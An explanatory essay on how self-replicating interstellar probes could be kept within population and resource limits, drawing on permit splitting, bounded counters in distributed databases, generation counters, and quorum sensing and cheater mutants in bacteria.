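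A site that misses the order is a smaller problem because the home system can repeat the order every century. A later broadcast will overtake the site's descendants, and they will receive it unless they have inherited the site's faulty receiver.

Instead of counting copies, the makers could also forbid building beyond a set distance from home. By Barlow's star counts, a sphere 400 light years in radius holds about a million systems, so a probe that measured its distance could help keep the total near a million without receiving any messages. But this too works only if each system gets one factory.

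### Dividing the limit before launch

Permits can cap the total even if the occupancy rule fails. The first probe leaves with a fixed number of them, each a right to build one copy. When it builds a copy, it uses up one permit and splits the rest with the copy.

For example, a probe with seven permits uses one and splits the other six, so that parent and copy have three each. Each of them uses one and splits the remaining two. Four probes now have one permit each, and each builds a last copy. The lineage ends with eight probes and no permits, although no probe ever knew what the others were doing. At every stage,

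permits used + permits held + permits lost = permits issued

Splitting transfers permits from one holder to another, and permits can be lost in accidents. Nothing in the scheme creates new ones, so the lineage can never build more copies than the makers issued permits for.

Database designers use the same idea. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) traces it to Patrick O'Neil's escrow method of 1986, which let many transactions draw on one quantity at once within a single database. The paper also describes the demarcation protocol of 1994, which similarly enforces limits on values held by different machines.

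The bounded counter keeps a number within a limit when several data centres can change it. Suppose a shop has 40 items and must never have fewer than 10. It can sell 30, so each of three centres gets the right to sell 10 without permission from the others. According to *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018), this is safe as long as these rights never add up to more than the amount available. For an upper limit, such as a maximum number of probes, the rights are to add rather than remove.

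Each centre records the rights it has received, given away and used. Only that centre can change the entries for what it has given away or used, so its own record of them is always up to date. Notice of rights sent by another centre may still be on its way, so a centre can underestimate its allowance but never overestimate it. The entries are running totals, and when two centres compare records they keep the larger figure for each entry, so receiving a message a second time changes nothing.

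Balegas and colleagues tested the counter on three Amazon data centres in the United States and Europe. Clients drew on a stock of 6,000 until it ran out. With an ordinary counter, they took more than the stock allowed, because the number could change between when a client read it and when the client reduced it. The excess grew with the number of clients. With the bounded counter, clients never exceeded the limit.

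The bookkeeping would work just as well for probes, but sharing would be much slower. A message and its reply took at most about 0.16 seconds between the data centres, so a centre running short could quickly request more from another. A factory would wait 200 years for a reply from a neighbour 100 light years away, which is still less than the 1,000 years Barlow allows for building.

### What the CAP theorem forbids

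Permits may seem to conflict with the CAP theorem. According to *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2023), Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 that a distributed system can have at most two of consistency, availability, and tolerance of broken links. Since links can always break, designers have to choose between consistency and availability. The later proof defines consistency strictly, as linearizability, which means the system behaves as if there were only one copy of the data and every change took effect instantly.

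A lineage cannot keep a count that is always current and that every probe can use without waiting. If a probe at one edge of the galaxy had to check with the other edge before making each copy, it would wait up to 200,000 years each time.

But probes can keep to a limit without a current count. Hellerstein (2026), in *Complete CALM*, points out that the original proof covers only linearizable registers (single stored values), although people often cite it as a general law. He identifies the tasks that machines can carry out consistently while cut off from one another. Other tasks require what he calls a commitment, a decision that permanently rules out some outcomes. Dividing permits is such a commitment, and a parent and its copy can make it while they are still side by side.

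Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, prove that AI agents sharing a spending limit cannot guarantee staying within it if they must be able to act while out of contact and have not already divided the budget. The proof applies equally to probes. Suppose one permit remains, it belongs to nobody, and probes A and B are out of contact. If each must be able to build when it is the only one that wants to, both will build when both want to, because neither can tell that the other wants to as well. Tossing coins does not guarantee that they keep to the cap, because both may get heads. Assigning the permit to A beforehand does, but B then has to wait or go without.

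### Permits that never arrive

A probe that fails in flight takes its permits with it, just as it would take any list of stars assigned to it. If half the permits travel at each split and one voyage in ten fails, each split loses 5 per cent of them on average. After 20 splits, the surviving share is

0.95^20 = 0.36

A founder with 1,048,575 permits could in principle produce a lineage of 1,048,576 probes, since the permits can be split 20 times. With these losses, the lineage would average about 376,000 working probes. The limit holds, but about 64 per cent of the permits never lead to a working probe.

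Fewer permits are lost when each factory splits them among more copies at once. If each factory shares its permits equally with ten copies, six rounds are enough for a lineage of more than a million, and 56 per cent of the permits lead to a working probe. But distance sets a minimum number of voyages, and a permit that travels to the edge of the galaxy in 500 hops has about a 1 in 10^23 chance of arriving.

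A parent might therefore want to reissue permits when a daughter fails to report. Zhu and Wang show the danger with a budget of two payments. Worker B makes one payment. Worker A sends the other, but the reply goes missing, so the controller assumes that A has failed and returns the money to the budget. B spends it, and then A's payment goes through, making three payments from a budget for two. Waiting longer would not have made the refund safe, because no wait is long enough for the controller to tell a failed request from one whose reply is late.

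Suppose that, besides the one probe in ten that fails in flight, one in a hundred arrives safely but with a broken transmitter. A parent that reissues permits whenever it hears nothing will also replace the permits of these working probes, which still hold the originals. On average, this increases the total by half a per cent at each split. The lineage is about 10 per cent over its limit after 20 splits and reaches about twelve times its limit after 500.

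To prevent this, Zhu and Wang keep doubtful amounts out of use until signed evidence shows what happened, or write them off permanently. They also allow a refund once a gateway that must handle every payment certifies that it never accepted the request and never will. Such a refund would not work for a distant daughter, because only the daughter itself could refuse its permits.

Expiry dates could make reissuing permits safer, but only if the permits expire before the daughter can finish its first copy, because expiry cannot undo a copy that already exists. On Barlow's timings, the daughter arrives in year 10,000 and launches its own daughters in year 11,000. Its permits could expire in year 10,500 unless the parent renews them. The daughter's arrival report would reach the parent in year 10,100, and the renewal would reach the daughter in year 10,200. If the parent had heard nothing by year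 10,500, it could take the permits back.

The parent then relies on the daughter's clock. A few days of drift would not matter, but if a fault reset the clock to zero on arrival, the daughter would treat its permits as valid for another 10,500 years, long after the parent had reissued them. The daughter could guard against this by checking its clock against the positions of nearby stars, which move by a noticeable fraction of a light year in that time.

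It would be simpler for the parent to keep the permits until the daughter reports, then send them by radio in a signed message. A failed voyage would then lose only the permit used to build the daughter, so about 90 per cent of permits would lead to a working probe. This method requires no clock. The parent can safely repeat a message that might have been lost, as long as the message states the total number of permits ever sent to that daughter, as in a bounded counter. Older sites with no vacant systems nearby could also send their spare permits to the front by radio, which travels about 110 times as fast as Barlow's front.

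A daughter that arrived with a broken transmitter would get no permits and so build nothing. Permits would still disappear when a factory failed after receiving them. The parent could not safely replace those, since it would again be treating silence as evidence of failure.

### Counting generations

A generation limit requires even less communication, because each probe needs only a counter that it inherits from its parent. Engineers worked on such limits as early as 1980, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The total depends heavily on when parents stop copying themselves. If every probe builds two copies and then stops, one founder leads to 7 probes after two rounds and 16,383 after 13. If parents build two more copies in every round, the totals are 9 and about 1.6 million.

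Ellery's *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* uses the second pattern. With r copies per machine in each generation, the population after i generations is

P = (1 + r)^i

For the galaxy, he suggests 24 generations with two copies each and gives a total of 424 billion machines. The formula gives 3^24, or 282 billion. His figure is the sum of 3, 9, 27 and so on up to 3^24, which counts surviving machines again in every generation. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, an earlier work by Ellery and Eiben, also contains this form of the calculation.

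Ellery would build the counter as a physical tail of blank magnetic memory cells. Before each round of copying, the parent removes one cell from its own tail, and its copies get tails of the same reduced length. Shortening the parent's tail is essential, because otherwise the parent could go on making copies forever. He prefers removing a real cell to changing a number in software because it is more robust.

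The tail works reliably for one copy per generation. For two, the machine needs a second counter to stop it after the second copy, and Ellery warns that if this counter fails, the machines could replicate uncontrollably, like cancer. Suppose a fault raises the number of copies per generation from 2 to 10 and every descendant inherits it. After 13 generations there would be about 3.5 x 10^13 machines instead of 1.6 million, even though every tail had shortened correctly. With permits, the same fault would do no harm, because the ten copies would have to share the permits that two would have shared.

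The main counter can also fail, as it does in human cancers. The protective ends of human chromosomes shorten at each division, which normally stops a cell after about 50 divisions. According to Ellery, 85 to 90 per cent of tumours have an active enzyme that lengthens these ends. Most other tumours lengthen them by copying material from one chromosome end to another. A machine has no such enzyme, but a faulty factory could still give its copies longer tails.

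As a backup, Ellery proposes a computer virus that activates when a machine begins a third copy in one generation. It would overwrite the machine's neural networks so that they could only reproduce their own settings and could no longer run the factory. He rejects the simpler option of cutting all the connections, because metal whiskers might grow across the gaps and reconnect them.

A generation limit high enough to let probes reach the edge of the galaxy would not usefully cap their total number, even if the generation counter worked perfectly. With 100-light-year hops, reaching the edge takes 500 generations rather than 24, and a limit of 500 would allow about 10^238 machines, far more than there are atoms in the galaxy.

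### What happens if permits are copied

Permits guarantee the cap only if probes transfer them without ever duplicating them. This is hard for a self-replicating machine, which has to copy its memory into each daughter. If the parent copies its permit count along with everything else, both end up with the full number.

A single error of this kind does limited damage. At the first split it roughly doubles the limit, and near the end it adds only a few copies. An inherited error is much worse, because every descendant repeats it. If a founder with 20 permits uses one, it and its copy each have 19. Both then use one, and the resulting four probes each have 18. After 20 rounds there are more than a million probes, because the permits now limit the number of generations rather than the number of copies. A founder that left with a million permits would allow a million rounds of doubling, which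 is no meaningful limit.

Permits that are numbered and signed, as a lineage might sign its claim markers, would be hard to forge but could still be copied, because the copy would have a valid signature too. A factory holding permit 512 cannot tell whether another factory 100 light years away has already used it. Neighbours could find the duplicate by comparing lists of used numbers, but only after both copies exist. Zhu and Wang list forged and copied rights among the faults that would invalidate their proof, and they assume that the software keeping the records is trustworthy. A lineage cannot assume this about an altered descendant, which might ignore its permits altogether.

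### Parts that a probe cannot make

A physical part is much harder to duplicate by mistake than a number in memory. Ellery and Eiben apply this idea to self-replicating factories on the Moon, where sodium and chlorine are scarce. The factories would need salt from Earth, and tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from a depot at the lunar south pole. Stopping either supply would prevent them from making magnets, and therefore motors. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that withholding salt would not work on Mars, and that the depots would become bottlenecks as the number of factories grew.

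In his 2022 paper, Ellery concludes that cutting off supplies would not work for interstellar probes, because their destinations would contain the same elements and there would be no central depot to close. A finished component could still work as a permit if the founders carried a fixed number from home and every factory needed one to run. At one gram each, the components for a factory at every star in the galaxy would total 400,000 tonnes, or 4 per cent of the mass of one of Barlow's probes.

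Such parts also make replacement easier. Ordinary permits limit the number of copies ever built, so a lineage whose factories wear out will eventually use its last permit and die out. A probe that recovers a part from a wreck can reuse it without proving that the old factory has stopped working, because the same part cannot run two factories at once. The limit then applies to the number of factories working at any one time.

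But parts have to travel with the probes, so they would suffer the losses that permits sent by radio avoid. After 20 splits, 36 per cent of them would be left, and practically none would survive 500 hops to the edge of the galaxy. The parts would also have to last, because any that wore out would permanently lower the limit.

The probes also have to remain unable to make the part themselves. A lineage that can build computers and reactors from rock might work out how to make it, given millions of years and many samples to study. Only one site would have to succeed, because it could then supply its own descendants and send the design to other sites by radio.

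## Growth control by local density, and its cheaters, in bacteria

A cap on the probes in one star system avoids most of the delay that makes a limit on a whole lineage hard to apply. Each working probe could broadcast a signal, and all could stop replicating once they detected enough signals. Many bacteria measure their density in a similar way, and biologists have engineered some to limit their own numbers using this measurement.

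### How bacteria measure crowding

Biologists call the method quorum sensing. In one common version, each cell makes a small signal molecule called AHL, which passes in and out of cells. Where cells are sparse, the molecules drift away or break down, so their concentration stays low. As the cells multiply, the concentration rises. Once it is high enough, the molecules bind to a receptor protein inside the cells, and the receptor switches on a set of genes.

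If each cell releases v units of signal per hour and a fraction d of the signal disappears each hour, N cells per millilitre sustain a concentration of vN/d. Doubling N or halving d doubles the concentration, so a few cells in a sealed pocket can switch on the same genes as a dense population in open water.

In nature, the signal mostly controls products that cells share. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* uses it to control dozens to hundreds of genes, including those for enzymes that digest protein outside the cell. A lone cell would lose most of the digested food to its surroundings, so releasing the enzymes is worthwhile only when many other cells are nearby. Natural quorum sensing seldom limits growth, although some cells of *Streptococcus pneumoniae* burst when the population is dense, and the survivors take up DNA from the burst cells.

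### A circuit that limits growth

*Programmed population control by cell–cell communication and regulated killing* (You, Cox and Weiss, 2004) describes a circuit that connects a quorum signal to a gene that kills the cell. The researchers moved the signal system from a marine bacterium, *Vibrio fischeri*, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. One added gene makes the signal molecule, AHL, and another makes its receptor. When enough AHL binds to the receptor, the receptor switches on the killer gene, whose protein poisons an enzyme that the cell needs to handle its DNA. As the population grows, the signal and the killer protein build up until as many cells die as divide.

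Their model has three equations, where N is the number of living cells per millilitre, E is the concentration of killer protein inside them and A is the concentration of the signal:

dN/dt = kN(1 - N/N_m) - dEN

dE/dt = k_E x A - d_E x E

dA/dt = v_A x N - d_A x A

In the first equation, cells multiply at rate k, slowing as they approach N_m, the most that the food can support. They also die at a rate proportional to the amount of killer protein. In the second, the signal drives production of the killer protein, which breaks down at rate d_E. In the third, cells release the signal at rate v_A, and it breaks down at rate d_A.

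At a steady density, all three rates of change are zero. If the population is far below N_m, the first equation gives E = k/d. Putting that into the second gives A = d_E x k / (k_E x d), and the third then gives the density:

N_s = (d_A x d_E x k) / (v_A x k_E x d)

For a culture at pH 7.0, the team used k = 0.970, d = 0.004, k_E = 5, d_E = 2, v_A = 4.8 x 10^-7 and d_A = 0.639. The formula gives 1.29 x 10^8 cells per millilitre, and including the food limit lowers this to 1.17 x 10^8. This equals the measured density because the team chose d_A to make it match, so the agreement is not evidence for the model. Predictions that did not depend on this choice are better evidence.

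| Prediction | Measurement |
|---|---|
| The density settles, perhaps after oscillations that die away | It peaked at 10 hours, halved by 12.5 hours, and varied by less than 5% between 28 and 62 hours |
| The density rises if the signal breaks down faster | Raising the medium's pH from 6.2 to 7.8, which speeds up the breakdown, raised the density from 4.9 x 10^7 to 2.0 x 10^8 |
| The killer protein stays at about the same level whatever the density | It varied by about 13% across the same range of pH, with no clear trend |

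Cultures with the circuit switched off reached about 1.2 x 10^9 cells per millilitre, so at pH 7.0 the circuit held the population to a tenth of what the food could support.

The oscillations die away only if d_A + d_E is greater than k. Here the sum is about 2.6 and k is about 1. If the signal and the killer protein lasted much longer, cells would keep dying after the population density had already fallen.

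The circuit also depends on differences between cells. At any moment, some cells have more killer protein than others or tolerate it less well, so only some die. Identical cells, as You and colleagues point out, would all die together once the protein reached a lethal level. Copies of one probe would be far more alike than bacteria, so a rule that made them destroy themselves when crowded could empty a system of probes. A local cap should make probes stop building instead, although it then can't correct an overshoot until some of them wear out.

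### How long the control lasts

Mutants that had escaped the circuit usually appeared after three to six days. At the steady density, an ordinary cell leaves one living descendant on average, while a mutant with a broken killer gene keeps doubling. By the model's figures, the descendants of one such mutant in a 50-millilitre flask could outnumber the ordinary cells after about a day.

In 2005, Frederick Balagaddé and colleagues ran the same circuit in an on-chip chamber that held 100 to 10,000 cells instead of about a billion. A smaller population has fewer divisions and so fewer chances of an escape mutation. The circuit kept working for hundreds of hours, although the cell density oscillated instead of settling.

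A star system with a local cap would also have a very small population. If one probe in a billion were built without its limit, a system of ten probes would almost never contain a defective one. But Barlow's plan calls for about 4 x 10^11 factories, and at that rate about 400 of them would lack the limit. Each of those could send daughters to other systems, so keeping every local population small would not protect the lineage from cheaters as well as it protected the cells on the chip.

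Spencer Scott and colleagues grew two competing strains together in 2017. Each strain carried a circuit with its own signal that made its cells burst when their numbers became too high, so the faster-growing strain no longer drove out the slower one. The review *Synthetic Biology Tools to Engineer Microbial Communities for Biotechnology* describes how such circuits make each strain's numbers rise and fall repeatedly.

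Separate signals would also matter if two lineages of probes shared a system. Suppose each starts with one probe, and one lineage doubles every 1,000 years while the other takes 2,000. If both stop when the combined total reaches 100, the faster lineage will have about 90 probes and the slower about 10. If each counts only its own probes and stops at 50, they end up equal.

In 2019, Michael Liao and colleagues tried replacing the whole population before mutants could take over. They made three strains, each able to kill one of the others and vulnerable to the third. Adding the next strain wiped out the previous one along with its mutants, and the rotation could continue indefinitely. This kept the circuits working for longer.

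Rotation would be much harder with probes. The replacements would have to come from an uncorrupted design and be able to destroy established factories. Any fault that made a factory immune to its replacement would end the rotation there.

Some newer designs separate the cells that measure from the cells that grow. *In Vivo Multicellular Feedback Control in Synthetic Microbial Consortia*, from 2025, reports a working pair of strains in which one senses the other's signal and adjusts the activity of one of the other's genes, though not its growth. The control works even when the two strains are present in unequal numbers. *Multi-Layer Autocatalytic Feedback Enables Integral Control Amidst Resource Competition and Across Scales*, also from 2025, models two controller strains that hold a third strain's population at a chosen level. A probe lineage could similarly leave counting to machines that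 cannot replicate. A mutation in a factory would then not affect the count, but could still stop the factory from responding to it.

### Cheaters that live off others' enzymes

Much of the evidence on cheating comes from *P. aeruginosa* grown in a broth where the only food is casein, a milk protein. The cells digest casein by releasing enzymes, which they do only if they have a working LasR receptor. Kelsi Sandoz and colleagues grew the bacterium this way in 2007 and found that mutants with a broken LasR had a growth advantage, because quorum sensing is a burden on the cells that do it. These mutants are cheaters because they release almost no enzymes themselves and eat what other cells' enzymes have digested. According to *Bacterial Quorum Sensing and Microbial Community Interactions*, they appear within 100 generations and reach 25 to 50 per cent of the population.

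Also in 2007, Stephen Diggle and colleagues compared mutants that could not detect the signal with mutants that could detect it but did not send it. Both kinds spread when mixed with normal cells. When each culture started from a single type, the normal cells did better, because the mutants had no normal cells to exploit.

Cheaters can also destroy the population they depend on. In *A Metabolic Trade-Off Modulates Policing of Social Cheaters*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2018) found that cheaters and cooperators reached a stable balance in a medium containing ammonium sulphate, but that without it the cheaters took over and the population collapsed. But in *Putting theory to the test*, a culture of cooperators alone, fed continuously on gelatin, stayed stable throughout a run of almost 200 hours.

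One way to hold cheaters back is to give cooperators a benefit they don't have to share. In *Bacterial Quorum Sensing and Metabolic Incentives to Cooperate* (Dandekar, Chugani and Greenberg, 2012), this benefit came from an enzyme that stays inside the cell and lets it feed on adenosine. Quorum sensing controls this enzyme along with the shared ones. A mutant with a broken LasR can still feed on casein that other cells have digested, but it cannot use adenosine. Dandekar and colleagues found that this can restrain cheating enough to prevent a collapse.

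The private benefit restrains only some kinds of cheater. *The Fitness of Pseudomonas aeruginosa Quorum Sensing Signal Cheats* tested both types of mutant for 48 hours in a medium containing adenosine. The cells that could not detect the signal gained nothing, but those that sent no signal still cheated successfully because they could respond to their neighbours' signal and make the enzyme.

### Do cooperators poison cheaters?

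Wang, Schaefer and colleagues (2015), in *Quorum sensing and policing of Pseudomonas aeruginosa social cheaters*, proposed that cooperators also punish cheaters. LasR helps switch on cyanide production, and they argued that it helps switch on cyanide resistance too. A mutant that loses LasR would then lose its protection against the cyanide its neighbours produce.

*Bacterial Cheaters Evade Punishment by Cyanide* (Smith, Cozart and colleagues, 2019) directly tested whether cyanide from cooperators holds back LasR mutants, the cheaters. The team mixed one mutant with every 99 cooperators, which could make cyanide in some cultures but not in others. After 24 hours, the mutants had gained equally in both. Cyanide added to separate cultures slowed the mutants no more than it slowed normal cells, while a strain without the resistance genes grew very poorly. Cyanide activated resistance genes with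 or without LasR. The team could not detect any cyanide in cultures with plenty of air, like those in the original policing study.

That is strong evidence against the poisoning explanation, but it is not conclusive. *Conditional quorum-sensing induction of a cyanide-insensitive terminal oxidase stabilizes cooperating populations* reports that quorum sensing does switch on a cyanide-resistant enzyme under some conditions. In *Collaboration between a temperate phage and Pseudomonas aeruginosa quorum sensing*, Chen, Traxler and colleagues (2025) transferred cultures daily for several weeks, whereas Smith's longest cultures ran for three days. Cheaters levelled off at 20 to 40 per cent in a normal strain, but four lines that could not make cyanide stopped growing soon after cheaters appeared. Making cyanide seems to help cooperators in the long run, but perhaps for a reason other than poisoning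 cheaters.

Chen and colleagues also found a strain that kept cheaters below 10 per cent without cyanide. Its genome contains seven dormant viruses, and LasR mutants were unusually vulnerable to one of them. The team put this virus into another strain that could not make cyanide and started 11 cultures, each with 10 per cent cheaters. All 11 were still growing at the end of the experiment, whereas 11 similar cultures without the virus had all stopped growing by the fifth transfer.

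But cheaters can also escape the virus. It enters through hair-like structures on the cell's surface, and LasR mutants that lacked these structures survived. The team sequenced three cheaters from an earlier culture, and one had a damaged gene for building the structures, which may have protected it.

Recent experiments by Mould and colleagues suggest that LasR mutants succeed mainly because they grow faster and use food differently, rather than because they cheat or otherwise interact differently with other cells. A probe could likewise lose its limit through a change that spreads for some other reason, such as faster building. *Novel dual regulatory roles of RpoA in quorum sensing regulation* (2026) links a change in social behaviour to a part outside the signalling system, RpoA, which belongs to the machinery that cells use to read all their genes. Checking only the software that counts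 neighbours could therefore miss a fault that changes how a probe responds to the count.

### Why restraint is harder to protect than sharing

A LasR mutant in casein broth starves without cooperators. But a probe that ignores a local cap mines its own material and builds its own factories, so it can replicate without cooperators, as could the *E. coli* mutants that escaped the killer gene. The balances that hold *Pseudomonas* cheaters at 25 or 40 per cent are therefore a poor guide to how common such probes would become.

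Even if all the probes in a system descended from one founder, that would do little to favour probes that obey the cap. In Diggle's experiment, single-founder cultures favoured cooperators because a culture of cheaters grew badly. A system full of probes that ignored the cap would grow well for a long time, because one asteroid belt can supply material for billions of them, and it would launch more daughters than a system that kept to the cap.

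The adenosine experiment suggests that it would be better to make something the probe needs depend on obeying the cap. For example, a new factory might start only after two other probes in the system had each counted the population and sent a start code. A probe that ignored the cap could build a factory but not run it. The first few factories would need an exemption, because too few other probes would be there to send the codes.

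An altered probe could escape by losing the code requirement as well as the cap. If the two faults are independent and each occurs in one copy in a million, both occur in one copy in 10^12. But Smith's cheaters kept their resistance to cyanide because the resistance genes had a trigger besides LasR. Likewise, if a factory had any other way to start, such as a maintenance mode, one fault might be enough for a probe to escape.

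### Deaf, silent and exaggerating probes

A faulty or dishonest probe could undermine a density signal by not responding to it (a deaf probe), not sending it (a silent probe), or sending too much of it. Suppose that obedient probes stop building when they count 100 working probes in the system, including themselves.

| Fault | Working probes when the obedient ones stop | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
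| Ten silent probes that still obey the count | 110 | The total stays at 110 |
| One deaf probe that still broadcasts | 100 | Its descendants keep multiplying, and no obedient probe replaces those that fail |
| One probe that is both deaf and silent | 100, plus its hidden descendants | The hidden line keeps multiplying while the others stay at 100 |
| One probe that broadcasts as 50 | 51 | It can swap its 49 false identities for real copies and end up with half the places |

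A silent probe gains little for itself, since a transmitter uses a tiny fraction of a factory's power and every probe in the system shares the extra room. But if half the probes go silent, the total reaches 200, and if all of them do, there is no cap. *Quorum sensing protects bacterial co-operation from exploitation by cheats* finds that *Pseudomonas* cells make less of the shared enzyme when few of their neighbours are cooperators. This is a safer response to missing signals than that of obedient probes under a local cap, which build more.

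A deaf probe gains much more. Even a partly deaf probe, which stopped at 110 instead of 100, could go on building after its neighbours had stopped, so any inherited errors in the threshold would tend to push it upward. Bacterial receptors also vary in sensitivity. *A balancing act* reports that cells with an oversensitive LasR grew faster than normal cells on casein, although their numbers then fell about fourfold over the next 20 hours.

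An exaggerated density signal harms the cells that respond to it. When You and colleagues added extra AHL to their cultures, cells with the circuit switched on could not grow, while the same dose did no harm to cells with it switched off. *Inducible cell-to-cell signaling for tunable dynamics in microbial communities* describes a strain with a similar circuit that responds to an added chemical, one dose of which killed the cells in more than 97 per cent of 406 tiny chambers. A rival that could imitate a lineage's signal could stop that lineage's probes from building in the same way, and any probes that could not detect the signal would then have an even larger advantage.

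Digital signatures would keep other lineages from imitating the signal, but they would not stop a lineage from issuing keys to probes that don't exist. A better defence is to count a broadcast only if a telescope also finds a factory's heat at the stated position. A rival would then need 50 power sources in 50 places to pass as 50 probes. Searching for heat would also reveal factories that don't broadcast.

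### Counting without a well-stirred flask

Shaking a flask spreads the signal evenly, so every cell detects about the same concentration. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so one probe 1 au away produces as strong a signal as 100 probes 10 au away. If probes measured only the total strength, a cluster near the star and another in the outer belt could each grow to the full cap, so probes would have to count separate identities instead.

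Spreading out does not reliably protect cooperating bacteria either. *Quorum-sensing and cheating in bacterial biofilms* (2012) found that cheaters could exploit cooperators in biofilms, the layers that bacteria form on surfaces, and made these layers thinner and less dense. Cheaters harmed growth more in biofilms than in liquid. But *Cooperative environmental engineering via biofilm formation can stabilize consumer-resource systems*, a 2025 model, suggests that forming a biofilm can help a population avoid collapse if the same signal controls both the biofilm and the shared enzyme.

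Within a star system, construction takes much longer than communication. Suppose 99 probes are working, the cap is 100, and a copy takes 1,000 years to build. If each probe detects one free place and starts to build, the system will have 198 probes a thousand years later. To prevent this, a probe has to announce a copy before starting it, and the others have to count that copy as if it were finished. When several probes announce at once, the one with the lowest identity number can take the place.

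Probes also have to remove failed neighbours from the count, much as AHL has to break down. If they keep counting a silent neighbour for 3,000 years in case it is repairing its radio, a replacement would arrive no sooner than 4,000 years after the failure. That delay is harmless in a system of 100, but it matters more when the cap is very small. If a system has two factories that each last a million years on average, and one fails, the chance that the other also fails within those 4,000 years is about 0.4 per cent.

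Probes in a system may be few enough to count exactly, which bacteria cannot do. Small numbers also make each error more serious, because one probe that fails to respond to the density signal is a tenth of the population in a system of ten, whereas one such cell is initially lost among billions. As a safeguard that bacteria lack, a new probe's parent and a neighbour could each simulate a full system before the probe starts and check that it does not build. Because this tests behaviour directly, it could catch a fault anywhere in the machine, provided that the fault was present before launch and the probe could not distinguish the test from a system that was really full.

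## Taking a fixed share of a system's material

A local cap limits the number of probes, but a few probes could still build enormous factories or dig up most of an asteroid belt. A resource quota limits how much material they can take. The probe surveys the system's material and multiplies the amount by a share that its makers chose before launch. It then keeps a running total of what it takes and stops when the total reaches the quota.

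The survey and the record can both be wrong. Let M be the true mass of the stock, M_est the probe's estimate, q the chosen share, and u the fraction of the extracted material that never gets into the record. The probe stops when its record shows q x M_est, but the record covers only 1 - u of the real amount, so

true share taken = q x (M_est / M) / (1 - u)

Past estimates of the asteroid belt's mass give an idea of how large the first error can be. Pitjeva and Pitjev put the mass at about 2.4 x 10^21 kg and list a 1990 estimate that was 4.6 times as large. Suppose a probe's quota is one eighth of the belt, the limit that *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan, 2019) proposes for human use of the Solar System, and that a fifth of the material it extracts goes unrecorded because it escapes as dust and fragments. If the probe relied on the 1990 estimate,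 it would take 0.125 x 4.57 / 0.8, or 71 per cent of the belt, while its records showed an eighth. If it relied on a 2001 estimate that was 25 per cent too high, it would take 19 per cent.

A larger error can make the quota useless as a limit. Estimates of the Kuiper belt's mass since 1997 range from 0.01 to 0.3 Earth masses, though some cover only part of the belt, and Pitjeva and Pitjev find about 0.02. If the belt's mass is 0.02, an eighth of the highest estimate is nearly twice the whole belt, and a probe that relied on that estimate could use all of the belt without reaching its quota. An estimate that is too low only leaves material unused, so a cautious probe would use the low end of its range.

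The probe could reweigh the belt periodically and correct its limit, but the measurement would be too imprecise to be a good check on its records. Pitjeva and Pitjev's margin of error, 0.7 per cent, is 1.7 x 10^19 kg, the mass of 1.7 billion of Barlow's fuelled probes.

The makers also have to decide whether the record covers everything the probe digs up or only what it keeps. In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, Freitas (1980) proposes that the probe collect its fuel, deuterium and helium-3, from the atmosphere of a gas giant or, alternatively, by breaking up a large comet. By his most pessimistic figure for helium-3, the probe would have to process about 2 x 10^17 kg of comet to fuel one copy. That is some 20 million times the copy's own mass, so a record of finished probes would leave out nearly all the material processed.

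### Several lineages in turn

Even if a lineage measures and records perfectly, its factory will eventually fail and its claim will lapse, and another lineage may then arrive and take its own share. If each lineage takes a share q of what it finds, the fraction left after n lineages is (1 - q)^n. The table compares this rule with two others, for a share of one eighth.

| Lineages so far | Left if each takes an eighth of what it finds | Left if each takes an eighth of the original | Left if all of them together take an eighth of the original |
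|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 77% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 51% | 37.5% | 87.5% |
| 8 | 34% | Nothing | 87.5% |
| 20 | 7% | Nothing | 87.5% |

If each factory lasts a million years, twenty lineages could use the system one after another in 20 million years, a short time in the life of a star like the Sun. Only a limit on the total taken by all lineages protects the stock for that long, and it works only if newcomers can tell how much has already been taken. A newcomer that measures the belt's mass and mistakes what is left for the original stock will take an eighth of the remainder, regardless of its instructions.

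Suppose a newcomer finds a mass M and evidence that earlier lineages took E. Under the joint limit, it may take

q x (M + E) - E

If the stock began at 100 units and the first lineage took its full 12.5, the second should take nothing. But if the second finds evidence of only half that extraction, it will put the original stock at 93.75 units and take about 5.5 more. If every later lineage also detects a fraction s of what has gone, the total share taken approaches

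q / (q + s x (1 - q))

Even poor evidence of past mining lowers the total a good deal. With q at one eighth, the total approaches 100 per cent if they detect none of the past mining, but levels off at 59 per cent if they detect a tenth of it and at 22 per cent if they detect half.

Shares that shrink with each new lineage would require less evidence. If the first lineage could take a sixteenth of the original mass, the second a thirty-second, and so on, the total would never exceed an eighth. Each newcomer would need to know only how many lineages came before it, though missing one would double its allowance. It could use the present mass as an estimate of the original, because at least seven eighths would remain. In the asteroid belt, even the twentieth lineage could take enough material for about 28,000 of Barlow's probes.

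### Evidence of earlier mining

A lineage could record on its claim marker how much material it has mined. But a lineage that had exceeded its share might understate the amount, and one trying to keep rivals away might overstate it, so newcomers would also need physical evidence.

In *Extrasolar Asteroid Mining as Forensic Evidence for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Forgan and Elvis (2011) work out how mining would change the belts of rock and dust around other stars. It would remove useful metals, break large bodies into small ones and heat some of the dust. But natural events can mimic each of these effects. For example, a collision between two large bodies also leaves an unusual mixture of sizes. Forgan and Elvis would therefore not treat any single sign as proof, but they would look more closely at a system that showed several.

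Slow mining leaves even less visible evidence. Forgan and Elvis calculate that extracting the iron from one 100-kilometre asteroid would take around 100,000 years at the rate people mine iron on Earth, about a billion tonnes a year. The star's radiation blows away the finest dust in roughly 100 to 1,000 years, so it would hardly build up. After the mining ended, the main trace would be a shortage of large bodies.

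A probe inside the system could look for the mines themselves. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) suggests that orbiters and rovers might recognise old mines by their shape. The size of a pit would give a rough idea of how much material came out of it, but miners who used up a whole asteroid would leave no pit to measure.

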